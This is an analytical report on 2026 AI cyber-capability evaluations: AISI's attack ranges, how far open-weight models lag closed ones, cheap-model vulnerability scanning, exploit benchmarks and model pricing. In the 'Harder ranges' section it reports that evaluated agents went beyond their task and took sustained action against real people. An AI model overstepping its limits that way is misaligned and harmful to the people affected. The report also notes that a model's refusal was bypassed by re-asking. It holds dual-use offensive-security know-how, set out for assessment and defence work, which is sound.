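AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four separate zones. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on computers that control industrial equipment. In both, the model starts with access to the network, so neither range tests whether it could break in from outside. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on a narrow task.

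In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Despite the size of the gap, an exact test shows that it is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at the task.

Suppose the two models are equally good, and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. The chance that one model gets exactly k of the nine is

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

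where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 6 this is 15.0%, for k = 7 it is 3.2%, and the chances of 8 or 9 add only 0.3%. So Mythos Preview would get six or more about 18.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 would be equally likely to get six or more, and doubling the figure gives p ≈ 0.37. Two equal models would produce a split at least this uneven in more than a third of such experiments.

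The result is also compatible with a very large difference. A 95% confidence interval runs from a GPT-5.5 lead of about 12 percentage points to a Mythos Preview lead of about 60. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, so 40 attempts at that price would cost $3,400. Running more attempts would be a cheap way to learn more about whether the leaders have converged.

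Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, and GPT-5.5 did not. If GPT-5.5 also had ten attempts, p is about 0.21, so this difference is no clearer than the one on the other range. Mythos Preview did better on both ranges, but GPT-5.5 did better on a set of narrow tasks when AISI first tested it, according to Axios. GPT-5.5 may therefore be stronger at single problems and Mythos Preview at long attacks, but the range results are too noisy to establish this.

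The Mythos Preview that succeeded six times was a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model AISI tested in April. The April checkpoint completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching the industrial part. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, half the newer checkpoint's success rate. If the improvement between checkpoints is real, Anthropic's model changed as much in a few weeks on this test as the newer checkpoint differs from GPT-5.5. If it is chance, the apparent lead over GPT-5.5 could be chance too. In either case, the names "Mythos Preview" and "GPT-5.5" can each refer to different checkpoints over time, so a ranking of providers can change without anyone announcing a new model.

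### Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 18 months

Anthropic had forecast that a rival would need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, and GPT-5.5 arrived after 16 days. Whether the forecast failed depends on how similar the capabilities must be and the date from which the time is measured.

Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff already had a version of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 followed 58 days later. That is still far less than six months, and OpenAI's staff presumably also had their model before its release. A stricter test would measure the time until a rival matched the newer checkpoint's six completions in ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by late July, two publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts. It doesn't name the models, so one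 or both could be Anthropic's.

AISI's tests suggest that the forecast greatly overestimated how long a well-funded rival would need to catch up. This is to be expected if capability depends mainly on compute and the leading companies have similar amounts of it. Anthropic may have underestimated how far along OpenAI already was, which outsiders couldn't see either.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were both far ahead of earlier models, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But the speed with which a rival matched the model is little evidence of how large the advance was. If two companies make the same large advance in the same month, neither has much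 of a lead, but defenders still face a new problem. Security companies have tested the sceptics' case more directly by trying to repeat Mythos Preview's findings with cheaper models.

### How far open-weight models lag on cyber tasks

In July, AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. It tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which may have been the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and looked for the closed models that performed most like them.

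On the 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for those released between January and September 2025.

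DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the cyber range than the headline lag of four to seven months suggests. It didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't a leading cyber model even then, so it was more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks. The four-to-seven-month figure describes the best open-weight model, not a typical one.

A longer lag on ranges than on narrow tasks would fit the theory that small error rates add up over many steps. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular cyber skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them.

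The lag in months implies a gap in time horizon. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of six to ten months means that closed models can handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long, and a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. But if the pace has increased since February, the shorter lag could mean a gap as wide as the old one. If horizons doubled every three months, for example, the shorter lag would mean tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long.

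All the closed models in these comparisons came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the reduction to four to seven months applies to an older level of capability. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers could reproduce the spring jump.

AISI made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards barely affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again.

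Models tested with equal token limits also differ greatly in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on narrow tasks that both always solved. The price of one range attempt with Opus would therefore cover about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repetition helps with narrow tasks, where the model only needs to find the flag once, but it helps much less if the model always stalls at the same step.

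### Kimi K3 and the development of exploits

Later in July, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It was at most about six months behind the American frontier on general benchmarks, and only one or two months behind by some measures, but it scored well below that frontier on the cyber tests.

The clearest difference was in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software vulnerability. The institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, and the final stage gives an attacker control of the target. The Decoder reported that the leading US models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The US models reached the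 final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 didn't reach it on any.

Unlike the comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, this result is far too lopsided to be due to chance. Two equally capable models attempting 41 tasks each would split 20 to 0 less than once in a million experiments. But the benchmark covers only one component of one browser. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests, and CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on this benchmark alone.

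The table compares Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones with earlier ones.

| Model | Reported | Average steps (of 32) | Full attacks (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as Opus 4.6, which was released in February. It was also the first open-weight model to complete the attack, about 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model that could. AISI had at first found this ability only in a model with restricted access. By the time Kimi K3 completed the attack, four publicly released closed models had also done so, and Kimi K3 would soon be available to download.

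One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But The Last Ones range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert somebody and leave the attacker fewer chances to try again. A reliable model is therefore more useful against a real target than the range results suggest.

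The Decoder suggests distillation as the reason Kimi K3 was so much further behind on exploits than on general benchmarks. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain little of it. A model trained on that dataset could do well at programming and office work without learning to write exploits.

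The scores fit this explanation, but Kimi K3 could also have scored this way because it is weaker on the hardest problems of every kind. On FrontierMath, where Anthropic's cyber filters would make no difference, it also trailed a seven-month-old American model. If distillation were the main cause, Kimi K3 should trail by clearly more on exploits than on equally hard problems in mathematics or ordinary programming.

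The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the cyber work in the tests. The scores measure the gap in capability, but for someone without special access, the gap between what Kimi K3 and a public American model will do could be much smaller, or even reversed for some tasks.

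### Harder ranges and the autumn models

AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models, and began building harder ones. In August, it reported that agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during an evaluation and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it could resume most evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause may partly explain why results for OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared only in December.

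AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first results from the hardest of the new ranges. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate route for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer than it did.

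GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. A week later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had also failed. The times and costs in the table come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Completed Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
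|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Never | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Never | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Never | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Every model in the table either always succeeded or always failed. Long attacks can produce this pattern because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If every error is fatal, a model that errs on 5% of steps completes a 100-step task less than 1% of the time, while one that errs on 0.1% completes it 90% of the time. A range can therefore go from impossible to easy within one generation of models, and a failure on it reveals little about how far behind a model is. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different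 instructions.

Success rate doesn't separate the two Astra models either, because a model with a true rate of 78% would still complete 12 attempts in a row about one time in 20. Cost separates them much better, since the older model's median cost was about two and a half times the newer one's. When every leading model can complete a range, the cost of an attack may be the most useful remaining measure.

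A setup mistake also made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. The models could reach protected internal systems from the start, as if they already had a foothold, although they had no login details. If AISI corrected this before testing Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, those two models faced a harder range than OpenAI's did. The next version will separately test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold.

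The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders. It was also much smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud services or real users, and it lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions will do. Zorz adds that larger budgets, better scaffolds or a human guiding the model could improve these results. The models might also rank differently on a range with active defenders, because stealth would matter as well as problem-solving.

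Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better on three other new ranges, which have basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, the restricted model that Anthropic released on 9 June. On one range, Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once.

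Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also had three and two successes on The Last Ones in April, and the new scores are just as compatible with a substantial difference between the models. AISI's conclusion is more convincing because it rests on three ranges. Moonshot released the model about four and a half months after Mythos 5 and published its weights 12 days later. That gap is within the July estimate of four to seven months, and AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held.

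It also answers a question AISI left open in July, whether open-weight models could reproduce the spring jump. Mythos 5 is a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model that performs like Mythos 5 has probably caught up with Mythos Preview too. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out just under seven months after Anthropic's April announcement, so Anthropic's forecast of six to 18 months was about right for open-weight models, though wrong for OpenAI. In a July projection based on general capability scores, Chinese models did not reach Mythos Preview's level until March 2027.

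Anyone can now get this capability without a provider's permission. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI didn't need to modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts costs about $140 per success.

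The ranges may give an incomplete picture of the model's abilities. Moonshot AI said it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. The model could therefore be level with Mythos 5 at moving through a network but still far behind it at exploiting software flaws, where Kimi K3 was weakest. Running ExploitBench again would test this. It would also be useful to know how easily someone with the weights could train the skill back in. AISI says people can often undo a model's training to refuse requests, but restoring a skill may take more work.

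By the time Moonshot published its weights, GPT-6 Astra had been out for about two months and could complete a cyber range that Kimi K3.1 Pro couldn't. Open-weight models had caught up with the best closed models of June, but not with those of September.

The results don't yet show whether the leading closed models are level with each other. Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model by December. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. AISI has said only that it expects to test other companies' frontier models on Zero Energy. If Mythos 5.2 can complete Zero Energy, OpenAI's lead on this kind of attack lasted about two months at most; otherwise, OpenAI was still ahead three months after GPT-6 Astra came out.

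## Attempts to repeat a leading model's security findings with cheaper models

AISI's cyber ranges test attacks on networks, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because it could find unknown flaws in source code and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic described several flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed, so outsiders could test whether other models would find them in the old code. AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, published such a test on 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement.

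*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, divides this kind of work into five stages. The last column of the table gives the state of the evidence in autumn 2026.

| Stage | The task | Are cheap models good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Decide which of thousands of files to examine | Often, by scanning every file |
| Detection | Spot what is wrong in a piece of code | For simple flaws, but they often miss subtle ones |
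| Confirmation | Separate real flaws from false alarms | Only with good software around them |
| Exploitation | Turn a flaw into a working attack | No, though a large open-weight model has come close to Mythos Preview |
| Repair | Fix the flaw without breaking anything | Probably, but few people have tested this |

### Testing models on preselected code

Fort gave eight small or cheap models a short function from FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, and told them where the function's input came from. The function contained a fairly simple memory error that could let an attacker take over a machine. All eight detected the error, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

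A second flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and takes several steps of reasoning to see. Fort graded the models' answers on this flaw from A+ to F.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran both versions of the function three times on each of these six models.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
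|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |

The models were wrong about the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs. A model that called every function vulnerable would have scored perfectly on the original FreeBSD test, so that test alone is weak evidence that the models can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

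Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". Anthropic's own procedure also ranked files, ran many copies of the model and filtered the results. Fort argued that if software can do that narrowing, a cheap model can examine everything, and its broader coverage can make up for its lower intelligence. AISLE sells such a system and can run it on many models, so this conclusion suits its business.

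Fort acknowledged that these models would do no better in a fully autonomous scan than they did in the tests. Others cited the result without this caveat. For example, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reported that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models.

### Removing the hints

Choosing the right function in advance removes most of the search. The FreeBSD function is about 60 lines long, in a kernel of 7.5 million lines. AISLE's prompts also sometimes included hints about what to look for.

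Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test without such hints. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole files containing the same two flaws and asked each model eight times per file to find the vulnerability. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Only three of the 80 answers named the right function as the main problem, and none fully explained the flaw.

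The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time but left out part of the explanation. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 gave one complete answer and seven that were mostly right, while Gemini missed the flaw all eight times.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, found a similar effect. They gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, and the models found the intended flaw in six of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the six. Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's short function, but it failed all three times when it had to search nearly 3,000 lines. (The paper attributes the sixth success to Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier it gives belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. The comparison therefore says little about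 Anthropic's models of 2026.)

These failures don't show that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws, because Semgrep asked each model one simple question, whereas Anthropic let its model run the software, test its guesses and try many times. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test closer to Anthropic's procedure. Vidoc Security first asked a model to divide a file into pieces, then started a separate agent on each piece. The agents could also read the rest of the project.

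| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan (cryptography) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg (video) | Partly | Partly |
| wolfSSL (cryptography) | Partly | Partly |

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in none of eight attempts in Semgrep's whole-file test, but in all three attempts in Vidoc Security's test. The two companies graded answers differently, but a gap this wide suggests that the procedure made a large difference. GPT-5.4 missed the same flaw under Vidoc's procedure, so the model mattered too.

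Vidoc Security used two of the best public models of the time, so its results are evidence that Anthropic was not the only company able to find these flaws, but not that cheap models are good enough. Vidoc sells a security product, and it tested only files it knew contained a flaw. Each file cost less than $30 to scan. At $30 a file, scanning the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel would cost about a million dollars.

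### Scanning a whole codebase cheaply

A week after its first post, AISLE tried scanning every file in a codebase. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that sends each file to GPT-5.4 nano, which was OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The model writes a short security briefing on the file, uses the briefing to look for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times. The program scanned the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100.

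After the model reviewed its own findings, hundreds of suspected flaws remained. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones more closely, with help from coding assistants, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. Cheap models can therefore find new flaws without being told where to look. But Fort doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way, and expects the program to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

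The repeated review greatly reduced false alarms. GPT-OSS-20B had wrongly flagged the repaired FreeBSD function three times out of three. Inside the program, it read the whole repaired file and didn't flag that function in any of three runs. It also found the original flaw in two of three runs.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent researcher who writes as clearbluejar ran AISLE's program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small open-weight models. Both missed the known flaw at first. With one of them, Gemma 4 31B, the program reported 30 flaws, but only one was real, and it wasn't the known one. Gemma then found the known flaw in all 17 further scans of the file containing it, so the first miss was bad luck. A defender wouldn't know which file to scan again, but could afford to scan them all several times, since the whole experiment cost about $12.

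More scans don't remove false alarms. Clearbluejar added a filter that took each suspected flaw and asked the same model whether an attacker could reach it. This cut Gemma's list from 30 suspected flaws to five, and the known flaw passed the filter in all five tests.

The largest of these experiments is also AISLE's. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small models the relevant files for 95 flaws that AISLE's system had discovered. After four scans, the best model had found 65. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the language most operating systems are written in. Twelve scans spread across three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four scans with the best single model found 65 for $128.

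HoF-Bench tested no leading models, so it doesn't measure how far cheap models trail them. Its sample may also favour cheap models, since it contains only flaws that AISLE's system could find. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared the two groups on flaws in web software. The open-weight MiniMax model had a similar detection rate to Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, but Claude did better than all three.

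### The cost of false alarms

A scanner's usefulness depends heavily on false alarms because most code is sound. Suppose a share p of functions contains a flaw, the scanner detects a share s of the flawed functions, and it raises a false alarm on a share f of the sound ones. The share of its reports that are real is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

If one function in 1,000 is flawed, a scanner that catches every flaw but has a 5% false-alarm rate will produce reports of which only 2% are real. For a scanner that also catches every flaw but has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the share is 50%. Both scanners would get the same score on a test that contains only flawed code.

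*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that models should be compared on the cost of the whole process at a fixed quality. Suppose an expert charges $200 to check each report. A cheap model produces 300 reports for $100, a leading model produces 20 for $10,000, and both sets contain the same five real flaws. Including the expert's fees, the cheap model costs $60,100 and the leading model $14,000. If a filter as effective as clearbluejar's removes five-sixths of the cheap model's reports without losing a real flaw, its total falls to about $10,100, making it the better choice.

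This example supports Fort's view that the system matters, but a better model can also replace part of the system. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) found that tools and context greatly improved the results of weaker models and barely changed those of leading ones. A company with a well-built scaffold therefore gains less from a leading model than a company that starts with a simple prompt.

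Epoch AI concluded in its June review that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. But companies got the best results when experienced researchers checked the model's findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

Open-weight models have since come much closer. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence, reports that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. In October, 94.5% of the reports from a system running the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro also proved correct. The two systems examined different code, so the percentages can't be compared directly. For code that experts had already examined for years, Lbath and colleagues found such high accuracy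 only in systems with restricted access.

In June, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* argued that AISLE's full system matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws, though not at writing exploits. By Fort's count, the FreeBSD project had credited AISLE and Anthropic with finding three flaws each. OpenSSL's April release credited AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one of the same five. These public credits are better evidence than a test on selected code, because the projects' maintainers confirmed the flaws. But they depend on where and how long each company looked, and Fort acknowledges that both may have unpublished findings. They also don't show what the cheapest models can do, since AISLE's commercial system is far more elaborate than the program it published.

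### Exploits

Epoch AI found a much clearer jump in exploit development than in finding flaws. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. The released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

Epoch AI could not measure the jump in finding flaws as well, because the best models had saturated every suitable benchmark it had. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had also offered them up to $100 million in free usage. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

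Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models at exploitation is hard to attribute to spending alone. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives results from two benchmarks built mainly by university researchers. On one of them, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 vulnerabilities and Opus 4.6 on 15, with the same two-hour limit.

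On ExploitBench, the browser benchmark that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3, every model could trigger the flaws. But Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw with the standard scaffold, though one did on two flaws with a private scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts.

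Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expected models of this standard to be widely available within six to 12 months, and exploit development to become "increasingly commoditized". The open-weight model GLM-5.3 suggests this forecast was, if anything, too slow. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back its weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In a later Anthropic comparison cited by Lbath and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

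However, Mythos 5 was still well ahead of GLM-5.3 in the scores that Z.AI published. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. On ExploitGym, with a six-hour limit, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130. These gaps are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result, since Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Differences in scoring may explain some of the discrepancy, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and Anthropic counted only complete exploits in its percentages. GLM-5.3 is also a large model, so neither result shows that the small models in AISLE's experiments can build exploits.

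### When one stage becomes a commodity

Z.AI also reported in its announcement that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws from a description. Epoch AI considers that benchmark essentially saturated. Mythos 5 completed nearly twice as many of the harder exploit tasks, so the models are not interchangeable even though their CyberGym scores are nearly equal.

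The models may also be close at repairing vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues report that the cheap DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of the real vulnerabilities in a benchmark, compared with 81% to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But a fix can pass every test and still leave the cause of the flaw in place. Lbath and colleagues found little evidence on how well open-weight models' repairs hold up in real software.

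Two models with slightly different average scores can differ greatly in how often they finish a job. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time at each of the first four stages, but the leader succeeds 50% of the time at the fifth and the follower 5%. Their average scores are 82% and 73%. If the job requires all five stages and the stages are independent, the leader completes it 33% of the time and the follower 3%. A test of only the first four stages would show no difference between them.

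An attacker starting from nothing has to find a flaw and exploit it, so the hardest stage limits what a cheap model can do. Fort points out that defenders can often skip exploitation because they only need to find and fix the flaw. For them, a cheap model in a good system may already be a close substitute for a leading one. Still, a model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves defenders much of the work of checking false alarms.

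## Prices, market shares and switching between providers

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on one benchmark in spring 2026, and running the whole test cost $33.27. About three months later, the company's cheapest new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 84.0% for $1.33, according to OpenAI. OpenAI then cut all of Luna's token prices by 80%, which would lower the cost of the same test to about 27 cents. Between April and September, however, the list price of OpenAI's flagship model doubled from $5 to $10 per million input tokens.

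### Old capability and the best model available

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen rapidly for years. *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026) cites an Epoch AI study of six benchmarks in which the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (Village, 2026) links to a companion study of more recent models. A task that cost 79 cents with GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025 cost about 2 cents with a newer model by the end of October 2026.

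List prices for flagship models, in dollars per million tokens, have moved differently.

| Released | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

The December price comes from TestingCatalog (2025) and the April price from gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens*. The November prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

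The trend at the top depends on which models count. OpenAI also sold a stronger version of GPT-5.2, called Pro, for $21 and $168. In April, Anthropic charged partners with access to Mythos Preview $25 and $125, according to CloudZero (2026), a company that sells software for tracking cloud spending. The best models of November were cheap by comparison. The price of the best model has therefore neither risen nor fallen steadily, and Du found the same for flagships in earlier data.

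Older capabilities become cheap because more suppliers can provide them. Better training methods let a much smaller model match last year's performance, and rivals and hosts of open-weight models soon sell something similar. The developer of a flagship model is often the first to undercut it with a cheaper one. In Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of its GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

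Customers who are satisfied with the cheaper model switch to it. Those who still buy the flagship mostly need its extra capability for their work, and few other providers offer it. The flagship's provider has little reason to cut the price until a rival catches up, and by then the provider may have a new flagship to sell.

Cheaper tokens don't always mean a smaller bill. In an example from Watkins, the price of a unit of AI work falls from a dollar to ten cents, but a job that used to take one unit now takes 50, so the bill rises from one dollar to five. AI agents use many tokens because they plan, call tools and check their work, sending the model all the earlier text again at each step. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent.

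### The cost of a finished job

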